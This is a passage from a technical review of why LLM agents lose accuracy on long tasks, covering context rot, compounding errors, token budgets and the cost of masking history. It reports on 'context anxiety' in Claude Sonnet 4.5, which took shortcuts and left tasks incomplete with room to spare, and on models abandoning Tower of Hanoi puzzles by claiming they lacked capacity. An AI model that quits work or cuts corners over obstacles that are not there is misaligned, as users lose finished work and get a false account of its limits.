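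The researchers checked 49 test settings on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Reasoning tasks mostly suffered from flipped preferences, and tasks with many similar keys mostly from blurred positions. Turning the fast pairs up or down accordingly improved accuracy in 63 percent of the settings for Qwen, by up to 20 points, and in 65 percent for Llama, by up to 25. These figures overstate the benefit because the researchers tried several strengths on each setting and reported the best result, using the same examples to choose the strength and to measure accuracy. The best of several tries often beats the baseline by luck.

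The third proposed mechanism is a shortage of long examples in training. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) shows that a training sequence of 2,048 tokens contains 2,038 pairs of tokens that are 10 apart but only 48 pairs that are 2,000 apart. Large distances are rare even when every sequence is full length, and rarer when many documents are short. Du and colleagues suspect that this explains their masked-text result, because the model had to connect the evidence to the question across distances that were rare in its training.

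A shortage of long text in training is a plausible cause, but it is hard to separate from the explanation based on RoPE, since a rotation angle is unfamiliar precisely because training rarely included it. Training on more long text should help under either explanation. The training explanation has the advantage of predicting large differences between models with the same architecture, and successive commercial models have differed a great deal in accuracy at the same context length. Another explanation of this type is that training rewards two kinds of recall, which accounts for weaker recall from the middle of the context.

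### When every step has to succeed

An agent can also fail on a long task for a reason that has nothing to do with reading. If each step succeeds with probability r, and a single mistake ruins the task, a task of H steps succeeds with probability

r^H

A 100-step task succeeds 37 percent of the time at r = 0.99 and 90 percent of the time at r = 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s) ÷ ln(r). Success falls to 50 percent at 69 steps when r = 0.99 and at 693 steps when r = 0.999. The formula does not include context length, so success would fall as tasks got longer even if the model read a million tokens as well as a thousand.

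The formula assumes that steps are independent, that r never changes and that the agent never repairs a mistake. The last assumption is often wrong for programming agents, which run tests and fix what fails.

Mittal argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (September 2026) that long agent runs do fail this way. The study covers 10,664 runs of nine models on four artificial tasks. In three of them, the model receives a series of operations, such as changes to account balances, and reports the result. In the fourth, the agent follows a hidden chain by calling a tool that reveals one link per call. The table shows the percentage of successful runs on the fourth task for five of the models.

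| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 7 | 13 | 33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 93 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 |

Mittal ran the other three tasks in three ways to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. In the first, the model got one operation per turn and kept the full history. In the second, it got one operation per turn with a shortened history and a record of the current state. In the third, it got all the operations in one prompt. Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by 0.64 with the full history, 0.50 with the shortened one and 0.67 in the single prompt. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, and that cutting the history to save money is likely to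 backfire.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Shortening the history made things worse, but it also removed information, as Mittal acknowledges in describing how the model loses the record of its own earlier reasoning. *T1* (2026) reports a similar problem in training a terminal agent. A faulty setting made 98.3 percent of attempts at a full summary fail, so the agents kept only a fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and their average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Lost context can therefore make runs longer. Mittal's experiment also used little context. Its thirty-two short operations probably come to a few thousand tokens at most, far below the 119,000 in the median step of the developers' logs, so the study provides little evidence about the lengths at which context rot is severe.

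The projections also don't follow from the formula. Mittal gives an average r of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 42 percent at 8 steps and 24 percent at 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 0.02, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero. No single value of r produces both projections, since 42 percent at 8 steps requires r = 0.90 and 24 percent at 100 steps requires r = 0.986.

The results in the table also fit the formula poorly. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87 percent of the time at 8 steps, so the formula gives 76 percent at 16 steps, but the actual rate was 13 percent. Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps than at 4, which the formula doesn't allow. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each one probably comes from only 15 runs. The formula fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but the only alternatives were a sudden threshold and a straight line.

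Mittal is the study's sole author, and the models are mostly old or small, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which date from 2024. The sharp collapse may be real for them, but it gives no basis for predicting how a current agent performs after a hundred steps. The study's data on accuracy within a run also suggest that r is not constant. The models got 58 percent of steps right in the first third of long runs and 44 percent in the last third, so something about the later steps made them harder.

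### Mistakes that stay in the history

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to find out what causes the fall in accuracy. Each model received a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number assigned to it. On every turn the model got one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of the runs, and accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

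The researchers then edited the model's past answers to vary how many were wrong while keeping the length the same, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, in proportion to their number, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A likely reason is that a language model learns to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

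Reasoning removed the effect of earlier wrong answers. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one, and their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps, which is far from r = 0.61.

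Two studies from the autumn of 2026 show how differently parts of a task can fail. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records, one per step. For each record, the model had to write a running count, add two numbers and flag any code it had seen before. On two machines, with 20 runs on each:

- The count was never wrong in 16,000 steps.
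- The additions went wrong at a fairly steady rate, below half a percent of steps on the first machine.
- The rate of first mistakes in recognizing repeated codes rose about sixfold after step 200. The model missed repeats from long ago and, increasingly, flagged new codes as old.

Late in the run, the agent had no more trouble than early on with repeated codes that were only 5 or 40 steps old. The task got harder because there were more old codes to confuse, and some were further back. An overall success rate would have made length look like the cause of the fall in accuracy.

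Then Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step. The model's count was wrong in every run, while the effect on the additions was too small to distinguish from zero. When Serval changed the count in the model's past answer by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each new message included a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps. The inputs never exceeded 24,401 tokens, a length at which a simple needle test would show no drop in accuracy, so the errors came from distraction and from earlier mistakes carried forward.

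Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, held the difficulty of the questions fixed. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B answered a question at every turn of 100-turn conversations that changed a budget, an inventory or a schedule. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, accuracy was 10 to 14 percent over the last 80 turns. When the model instead got an exact summary of the current state, computed by a program, accuracy was 82 to 86 percent.

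That gap rules out harder questions as the cause, but little else. The summary shortened the input, removed the model's wrong answers and did the bookkeeping for it, all at once, and Şenol says the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the loss. The experiment also shows how such failures can go unnoticed. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, the similarity between repeated samples of its replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98, with the model confidently continuing from a wrong state.

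### Conversations that go wrong early

A model's accuracy can fall even without a long context or many steps. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task. On average, the models performed 39 percent worse when their instructions were spread over several messages than when they got the same instructions all at once. The best multi-message conversations were only somewhat worse than the single-message ones, but the gap between the best and the worst was much wider. Models tended to guess at missing details, give a complete answer too early and then stick with it when later messages contradicted it.

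These conversations are too short for context rot, and the total information is the same in both versions. The loss comes from the model committing to a wrong answer, so it is closer to self-conditioning than to a problem with reading the context. Şenol's first experiment supports this. On 48 mathematics problems revealed over four to nine turns, GPT-4o-mini solved 90 percent when it saw only the user's messages and 69 percent when it also saw its own earlier replies. Mistral-7B fell from 35 to 6 percent, and Llama 4 Scout fell from 96 to 85 percent, though the drop for Llama 4 Scout could be chance.

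Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models aren't at fault, because users leave out what they want and models fill the gaps differently from how the users meant them. When they added a component that rewrote the user's messages as explicit instructions for the model, the losses shrank considerably. If they are right, the result matters less for an agent that works alone from a clear description, since tool results don't leave the user's wishes open in the same way. It matters more in the developers' logs, where people steer the agent with one short request after another. But the objection doesn't apply to Şenol's comparison, in which the user's messages were identical and only the model's own replies differed.

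Programming agents show signs of the same problem. According to a survey, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), agents in long conversations increasingly reread files they have already processed and repeat tool calls that have already failed. Either habit could come from misreading a long history, from a wrong belief formed early on, or from both. Telling these causes apart would take an experiment like the one Sinha and colleagues ran on running totals. Researchers would stop a real agent at step 100, correct the mistakes in its history without shortening it, and see whether it recovers.

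## Token budgets and behaviour near the limit

An agent on a long task can also fail because it runs out of tokens, or because the model stops early with plenty left. A token budget is any limit on tokens, and an agent usually works under several at once.

| Budget | Who sets it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The provider | An error, a cut-off answer, or the loss of the oldest messages |
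| Maximum output | The provider, or the developer at a lower level | The answer breaks off |
| Reasoning cap | The developer | Reasoning ends, and the rest of the output limit is left for the answer |
| Spending cap | The user or the agent's software | The software ends the run |
| Compaction threshold | The agent's software | The software replaces the history with a summary and continues |

### What happens at each limit

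Suppose a request to a model with a 200,000-token window contains 190,000 tokens of input and allows 20,000 tokens of output. According to Anthropic, Claude models older than the 4.5 generation reject this request with an error. Models from 4.5 onward accept it but cut the answer off after 10,000 tokens and return a code indicating that the window is full. Software that doesn't check for this code will treat the incomplete answer as complete. Chat products can instead drop the oldest messages, which keeps the conversation going but can lose the user's original request.

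The output limit covers both reasoning and the answer, so a model with a low limit can run out of tokens before it answers. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) allowed small reasoning models 1,024 tokens for both, and the original models left 78 to 100 percent of their responses unfinished, depending on the model and the test. Even with 16,384 tokens, the smallest model left 62.5 percent of its responses to one set of mathematics problems unfinished. A separate cap on reasoning prevents this by reserving part of the output limit for the answer. Anthropic says Claude may not use its whole reasoning allowance, especially above 32,000 tokens.

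Spending caps apply to a whole run. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-agent, a research agent for programming, has a dollar limit per task and submits whatever edits it has made when a run exceeds that limit. The paper also reports that nearly half of the runs in some published tests ended at the cost limit or with an error.

Compaction usually starts before the window is full. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) recorded the requests that several agents sent. Codex compacted at about 145,000 tokens when its window was set to 200,000, and at 170,000 to 190,000 with its default window. Claude Code first trims old tool results and writes a summary only when the context is close to the limit.

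### Dividing up a 200,000-token window

The history can't use the whole window. The next table sets aside roughly 7,850 tokens for what Claude Code loads in Anthropic's example session, an assumed 15,000 for the definitions of extra tools the user has connected, and 20,000 for output, the amount Busch and colleagues reserved for every agent they tested.

| Part of the window | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
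| System prompt | 4,200 | 2.1% |
| Notes on the project's conventions | 1,800 | 0.9% |
| Other items loaded at the start | 1,850 | 0.9% |
| Definitions of extra tools | 15,000 | 7.5% |
| Reserve for output | 20,000 | 10.0% |
| Left for the history | 157,150 | 78.6% |

At 1,750 tokens per step, the history fills its share after about 90 steps. If the software compacts at 145,000 tokens, as Codex did, the first summary comes after about 70 steps. A million-token window with the same fixed parts would have room for about 547 steps.

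### Length or nearness to the limit

*SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for running several programming agents, mentions an agent with 180,000 tokens of context that began to call functions with signatures that didn't exist in the code. The context filled 90 percent of the 200,000-token window, so either its length or its closeness to the limit could explain the errors.

A thought experiment helps to separate the two. Suppose that a model receives 190,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window, and that the same model then receives exactly the same tokens in a million-token window. The size of the window doesn't enter the network's calculations. It is a limit that the provider's software enforces, so the model would give the same answers, apart from the randomness in how it picks each word. A difference could arise in only a few ways:

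- The answer could run out of room, since one window has 10,000 tokens left and the other 810,000.
- The agent's software could compact the history in the smaller window, so that the tokens were no longer the same.
- The input could include a statement of how much space remains, which would also make the tokens different.

In practice, the larger window often belongs to a different model. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares models pretrained with windows of different sizes. Longer windows improved next-token prediction at first, but made it worse once the window was roughly 15 to 32 times as long as the average test text. A model trained with a million-token window could therefore do worse on 190,000 tokens than one trained with a shorter window, for reasons unrelated to the limit.

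Most published tests can't separate the effect of input length from the effect of being near the window's limit. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) measures input as a share of the window, but it tests only Qwen2.5-7B, for which 90 percent of the window is always the same number of tokens. Its short and long inputs also come from different sets of questions. Veseli and colleagues used models with several window sizes, including two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with windows of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, but those models also differ in their training.

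*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tests one model, Qwen3.6, on the same 169 programming tasks with three window sizes from 20,480 to 262,144 tokens. Scores were higher with larger windows, but the three tests ran one after another, so other changes could have contributed. At the largest size, fewer than 1 percent of tasks reached the limit, so that test provides little evidence about work close to it.

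OpenAI's MRCR v2 results give a rough test of whether models do worse near their token limit. GPT-5.2 nearly matched GPT-5.4 up to 256,000 tokens, which is the end of GPT-5.2's window but only about a quarter of GPT-5.4's. These are different models, but if being near the limit greatly hurt performance, GPT-5.2 should have fallen further behind.

Longer contexts lower accuracy even far from the limit. The small Llama model in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* lost more than half of its accuracy on the addition task with about 6 percent of its window in use. The evidence best supports the view that quality falls with length, and that the limit matters mainly when the software acts on it or the model's output shows signs of anticipating it.

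### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and context anxiety

In September 2025, the company Cognition rebuilt its programming agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) reports that the model summarized its progress and hurried to finish as it approached its context limit. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even when it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety". The model's estimates of its remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low.

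An instruction at the start of the prompt didn't stop the shortcuts, so Cognition put reminders at both the beginning and the end. It had more success when it switched on a test version of the model's million-token window but capped the context at 200,000 tokens, and the shortcuts disappeared.

This is the closest anyone has come to the thought experiment, because the model and the permitted length stayed the same while the apparent limit changed. It is good evidence that a perceived limit can by itself make work worse, but Cognition gave no figures for the effect and didn't describe a controlled comparison.

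Anthropic found the same behavior in its own long programming runs. Compaction wasn't enough to fix it, so the software had to clear the whole context and start a fresh agent with written notes on the work so far. The behavior was gone in the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, which made the restarts "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

### What models receive about their remaining tokens

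In mid-2026, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 their total token budget at the start of a conversation and an update after each tool call, such as 35,000 of 1,000,000 tokens used and 965,000 remaining. Anthropic says this lets a model keep working to the end without guessing how much space is left. For agents whose software compacts the history, Anthropic also suggests a prompt telling the model that compaction is automatic and that it should not stop early.

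A separate feature lets developers set an advisory token budget across a series of steps. Anthropic's *Task budgets* lists support for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. The budget covers reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output, and the model receives a countdown to help it finish within the limit. According to Anthropic, developers should set the total once, because lowering the stated remainder with every request invalidates the prompt cache.

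For Fable 5, the advice is the opposite when the count shows remaining context rather than a budget the developer wants the model to respect. jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends hiding remaining-token counts from the model. If the software must show them, the summary recommends adding that ample context remains and that the model shouldn't stop or suggest a new session. The early-stopping problem therefore seems to have continued after Opus 4.5.

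### Giving up with tokens to spare

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured context anxiety in six models using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need 4,095. Every problem fitted well within the models' output limits. A panel of language models read each response and flagged statements such as "exceeds my capacity".

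The share of failures in which the model gave up in this way ranged from 5.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.3 percent for DeepSeek R1. Sonnet 3.7 does not receive a running token count, so a model can cite a lack of space and give up even without one.

Among responses from the same model with the same number of disks, accuracy was 15.3 points lower when the response included such a statement. Correct answers that included one were 54 percent longer. Models overestimated their token use by about 24 percent in responses with these statements and underestimated it by 19 percent in the others.

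Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the work causes models to give up. Their evidence that the overestimate comes first is weak, because they asked for the estimates after the model had finished. A response that was already going badly could also have led to both the anxious statement and the wrong answer. Their training experiment, in which they trained GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions without anxious statements, gives stronger evidence. On seven-disk puzzles, a size not used in that training, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 63 to 34 percent, but accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 percent, so most of these failures had other causes.

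### How many tokens a task takes

Setting a token budget requires some idea of how many tokens a task will use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times each. Total tokens differed by up to 30 times between runs of the same task, though on average the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Professional developers' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to token use. Of the tasks they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

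More expensive runs were not reliably more successful. When the researchers ranked each task's four runs by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved, while for GPT-5 the difference was under half a million.

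This doesn't mean extra tokens are useless. A run often uses many tokens because the agent is stuck, so failure may cause high token use as much as the reverse.

Bai and colleagues also had the agents predict their own token use. Before estimating, an agent could inspect the code and run commands but not attempt the fix. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, so the predictions accounted for at most about 15 percent of the variation. All eight models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the estimate cost more than twice as much as the task.

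Estimates made during a task also tend to be too low. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) replayed recorded runs to five models and asked them at each step to estimate a range for the remaining budget use or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, estimates that were too low outnumbered those that were too high. On runs that later failed, models still rated success as feasible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget had been used. Stopping as soon as a model declared a task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

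### Whether a cap works better when the agent knows about it

Nabi and colleagues tested token caps by experiment, which avoids the confounding that arises because stuck agents use more tokens. An agent received a short faulty program and could make up to ten attempts to repair it. In the main test, each condition had 544 runs on 136 tasks. The cap of 1,532 tokens was about twice what a first attempt used, and the whole context counted against it again at every call. As a placebo, one group of runs received an unrelated sentence of the same length as the budget notice.

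| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Cap stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced without notice | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, with an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

The cap cut success by 20 points and tokens per solved task by a factor of about 12. Success was 4.4 points higher when the cap was stated, but this is not evidence that stating it helped, because an unrelated placebo sentence raised success by 7.2 points. The difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

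Much of the saving came from runs that would have failed anyway. Without a cap, 136 runs hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens and must have used most of the uncapped group's tokens. But the cap also stopped runs that would have succeeded on a later attempt. The programs were tiny and the main model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, was far from the strongest, so the 20-point loss doesn't carry over to other agents or looser caps.

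A short trial run may be a better basis for a cap than the agent's own prediction. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five SWE-bench Verified tasks, varying the task description and the amount of reasoning. The costs of repeated runs with the same settings typically differed from their average by a factor of about 1.34. Predictions of a new task's cost from the other four had a median error of 161 percent, but one 11-cent trial run cut this to 36 percent. Multiplying the prediction from the trial run by 1.9 was enough to cover the cost in 90 percent of the settings. Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98 percent of the time, so the multiplier may be too low for harder tasks, where Bai and colleagues found the widest differences between runs.

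## When shortening the history saves money

An agent's software can shorten the history by deleting old messages, replacing the history with a summary (compaction), or replacing old tool outputs with short placeholders (observation masking). The usual argument for shortening is that the provider charges for the whole history at every step, so fewer tokens should lower the bill.

Shortening the history does not always save money. With prefix caching, cached tokens cost less than fresh input, and an edit early in the prompt means the tokens after it are charged as fresh input again. Agents also tend to take extra steps when information they need has been removed.

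### The break-even rule

Suppose the software deletes an old tool output of B tokens, and S tokens come after it in the prompt. The deletion breaks the cache for those S tokens, so the provider charges the full price for them instead of the cache-read price c. Measured in fresh tokens, this costs an extra (1 − c) × S, once. Each remaining step then has B fewer tokens to read from the cache, which saves c × B. With R steps remaining, the deletion pays only if

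R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

The table works this out for a deleted output of 1,000 tokens with 5,000 tokens after it.

| Cache-read price | Saved per remaining step | One-off cost | Steps needed to break even | With cache writes at 1.25 times the input price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 (no discount) | 1,000 | 0 | None | Not applicable |
| c = 0.1 | 100 | 4,500 | 45 | 58 |
| c = 0.025 | 25 | 4,875 | 195 | 245 |

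Without a discount on cache reads, the deletion saves money immediately. At c = 0.1 it saves money only after more than 45 further steps, and at the rate of Claude Fable 5.2 only after more than 195, because deleting old text saves less when cache reads are cheaper.

Masking old tool outputs in groups recovers the cost of each edit much sooner than masking them one at a time. Suppose each step adds 1,750 tokens, of which 1,500 are tool output, and the software always keeps the last ten outputs. If it masks one old output at every step, each edit removes 1,500 tokens but makes the provider reprocess about 17,500, and the savings take 105 more steps to cover that cost at c = 0.1. If it waits and masks ten outputs at once, the edit removes 15,000 tokens and the provider reprocesses about 20,000. The savings then cover the cost in 12 steps at c = 0.1 and 52 at c = 0.025.

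### The Huawei experiments

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions at Huawei in more than 20,000 runs of seven open models on programming tasks, reported in *Context Has a Price*. They recorded fresh input, cached input and output separately, so they could price the same runs at different rates. Output cost four times as much as fresh input in the main results. They wrote down their hypotheses before each experiment, but only in internal records.

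The main test of removing context used 201 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and compared five methods with leaving the history alone:

- Rolling masking kept the latest ten tool outputs and masked the rest, so it changed the prompt at every step after the first ten or so.
- Batched masking waited for twenty outputs to accumulate, then masked the oldest ten together.
- Break-even masking masked everything older than the latest ten outputs whenever the rule above held at c = 0.1. It estimated the remaining steps from earlier runs.
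- Summarization condensed the older turns with an extra model call, again keeping the latest ten.
- Reflection used extra model calls to rewrite individual old outputs in a shorter form.

The table shows the change in cost relative to an unmodified history.

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B, c = 0.1 | Qwen3.6-27B, c = 1 | Qwen3-Coder, c = 0.1 | Qwen3-Coder, c = 1 | Qwen3.8-27B, c = 0.1 | Qwen3.8-27B, c = 1 |
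|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling masking | +116% | −19% | +87% | −25% | +76% | −24% |
| Batched masking | +5% | −22% | +12% | −4% | −14% | −33% |
| Break-even masking | +3% | −26% | +2% | −21% | +7% | −21% |
| Summarization | +22% | −14% | +28% | +3% | −19% | −53% |
| Reflection | +36% | +4% | +31% | +7% | +29% | +2% |

Rolling masking saved money without a cache discount but roughly doubled the cost with a 90 percent discount. It stopped saving money once the cache-read price (c) fell below 0.38 to 0.55, depending on the model, which is far above current prices. Break-even masking avoided most of the loss, but at c = 0.1 it didn't cost less than an unmodified history on any of the three models. When Yang and colleagues set it for c = 0.025, few deletions met the break-even condition, so it masked about 7 outputs per run instead of 36 and cost almost exactly the same as an unmodified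 history.

The longer a run, the more steps a deletion has to recover its cost. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 171 steps per task, and break-even masking cut its cost by 12.7 percent at c = 0.1. Summarization was the cheapest option for Qwen3.8-27B at both prices, but the model also solved fewer tasks with it.

Yang and colleagues then asked which methods would save money throughout the current price range, with c from 0.025 to 0.1 and output at four to six times the input price. None of the 33 combinations of method, model and agent software did. The test was demanding, since a method that saved money at c = 0.1 but lost money at c = 0.025 failed. They calculated costs from token counts instead of invoices, and ran the models with extended reasoning switched off. The sign change for rolling masking is well supported, since it appeared in all five models they tested and in two agent programs. The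 exact percentages probably won't carry over to the strongest commercial agents.

### Agents take more steps when information is missing

The break-even rule assumes that shortening the history doesn't change the agent's actions. To measure the effect of any change, Yang and colleagues recalculated the cost of the unmodified runs as if the software had masked the history but the agent had acted the same way. The difference between that figure and the cost of the real masked runs is the cost of the agent's changed behavior. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B at c = 0.1 in two agent programs, SWE-agent and the simpler mini-SWE-agent.

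| Agent software | Masking | Change in cost with the same actions | Added by changed behavior | Total | Extra steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Rolling | +90% | +26% | +116% | 5.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Batched | −3.4% | +8.2% | +4.9% | 2.9 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Break-even | −3.7% | +6.5% | +2.8% | 2.7 |
| SWE-agent | Rolling | +52% | +49% | +101% | 23.7 |
| SWE-agent | Batched | −21% | +45% | +24% | 23.2 |
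| SWE-agent | Break-even | −15% | +25% | +9.6% | 23.4 |

In SWE-agent, batched masking would have saved a fifth of the cost if the agent had taken the same steps as before. Instead, the runs grew by 23 steps and cost 24 percent more. In mini-SWE-agent, almost all the extra steps were file reads and searches, and none were edits, so the agent was mostly fetching information again. Separating the saving from the cost of the extra steps is only an accounting method, because an agent with a masked history would never have taken exactly the same actions.

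Replacing old outputs with digests instead of placeholders reduced the loss. The researchers wrote a program that kept the definitions, search hits, file paths and test results from each old output. On 78 tasks in SWE-agent, the digests cost 17.7 percent less than batched placeholders but 2.4 percent more than the full history. They saved 13 to 17 percent for GLM-4.7-Flash at c = 0.1, but at c = 0.025 they cost more than the full history.

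The team also tried shortening each long output once, before adding it to the history. This never breaks the cache, so by the rule it should save money at any price. But runs grew from 52 commands to 60, and the cost at c = 0.1 rose by about 4 percent.

### Adding code to save searching

If missing information makes agents search, giving them the right code at the start might save money. Yang and colleagues tested this too. A search model used the bug report to find likely places for the fix. The agent then received the three most likely functions in full, the locations of seven more, and related code, up to about 14,000 tokens in total. The software replaced this package with a list of locations at the first edit or the eighth turn, whichever came first.

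With the Qwen models in the team's own simple agent, the package cut commands for reading and searching by 18 to 34 percent. Random code of the same length had no such effect, so the reduction depended on the code's relevance. But in the main experiments, runs with the package cost 33 to 42 percent more at c = 0.1, and 25 to 33 percent more with no cache discount. The agent's success rate did not measurably improve, and on 217 tasks that the team had not used before, it changed by 0.0 points.

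Only about an eighth of the package could save the agent real searching. An agent without the package never opened 80 percent of the code in it and found another 7 percent within three commands. Smaller additions did better. The three functions alone, about 1,200 tokens, gave a third to a half of the full package's reduction in searching and changed the cost by between −12 and +5 percent.

Such tests can easily mislead when runs share a cache. The package first appeared to raise the cost on SWE-bench Verified by 8 percent, because the team did the runs with and without certain variations side by side on one server, where they reused each other's cached text. When the team counted only what each run could have cached by itself, the increase was 36 percent.

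### Masking that halved the bill

Much of rolling masking's good reputation comes from *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025). They ran SWE-agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and compared three ways of handling the history: leaving it unmodified, masking all but the latest ten tool outputs, and summarizing it with a language model. In a preliminary test, tool outputs made up about 84 percent of an average turn, so masking removed most of the text that accumulates.

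| Model | Full history, cost per task | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Masking was cheapest in four of the five setups. Summaries lost some of their advantage because the agent ran for longer with them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, runs averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Generating the summaries took up to 7.2 percent of the cost of a task, partly because each summary call arranged the text in a new way and so couldn't use the cache.

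These savings seem to contradict the results of the Huawei experiments, which used the same setting of ten outputs and, in one case, the same agent software. Pricing explains the Qwen3-32B savings, because Alibaba's price list had no discount for cached input on that model, and Yang and colleagues also found savings at c = 1. Pricing doesn't explain the Gemini savings, because Gemini's provider did discount cached tokens. The cache may have served fewer of Gemini's requests than it could have, in which case masking would have forfeited less of the discount. Masked Gemini runs were also slightly shorter than unmodified ones, whereas masking lengthened the Huawei runs in SWE-agent. For an agent with a high cache hit rate, such as those in the developers' logs, the Huawei numbers are the better guide.

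### Fewer tokens at the same price

Other tests from 2026 also show that using fewer tokens doesn't always save money. *TokenPilot* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini through a benchmark called Claw-Eval as one continuous session. With the full history, the run used 710 million cached input tokens and 22 million fresh ones, and cost $81.52. A method that prunes low-value text from the prompt cut total input by a third, to 437 million cached and 49 million fresh tokens, but the run cost $81.69 because the extra spending on fresh input offset the savings on cache reads.

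*Parsing the Stream* (2026) compares an agent's full history with a shorter, curated record of it and finds that caching can reverse which one is cheaper. On a task with a chain of 60 links, the full history cost $2.03 without caching and the curated record cost $0.74. With caching, the full history cost $0.374 and the curated record cost $0.66, because its periodic refreshes kept forcing new cache writes. However, the full history was less reliable.

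Extra output can also cancel the saving. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), data-analysis agents rewrote a compact memory at every step. This kept each prompt to about three times the size of the first one, compared with fourteen times when the agents kept the full transcript. Total input barely changed, because the rewriting needed its own calls. The agents with compact memory produced 2.3 to 3.5 times as much output as those with the full transcript, and cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much to run.

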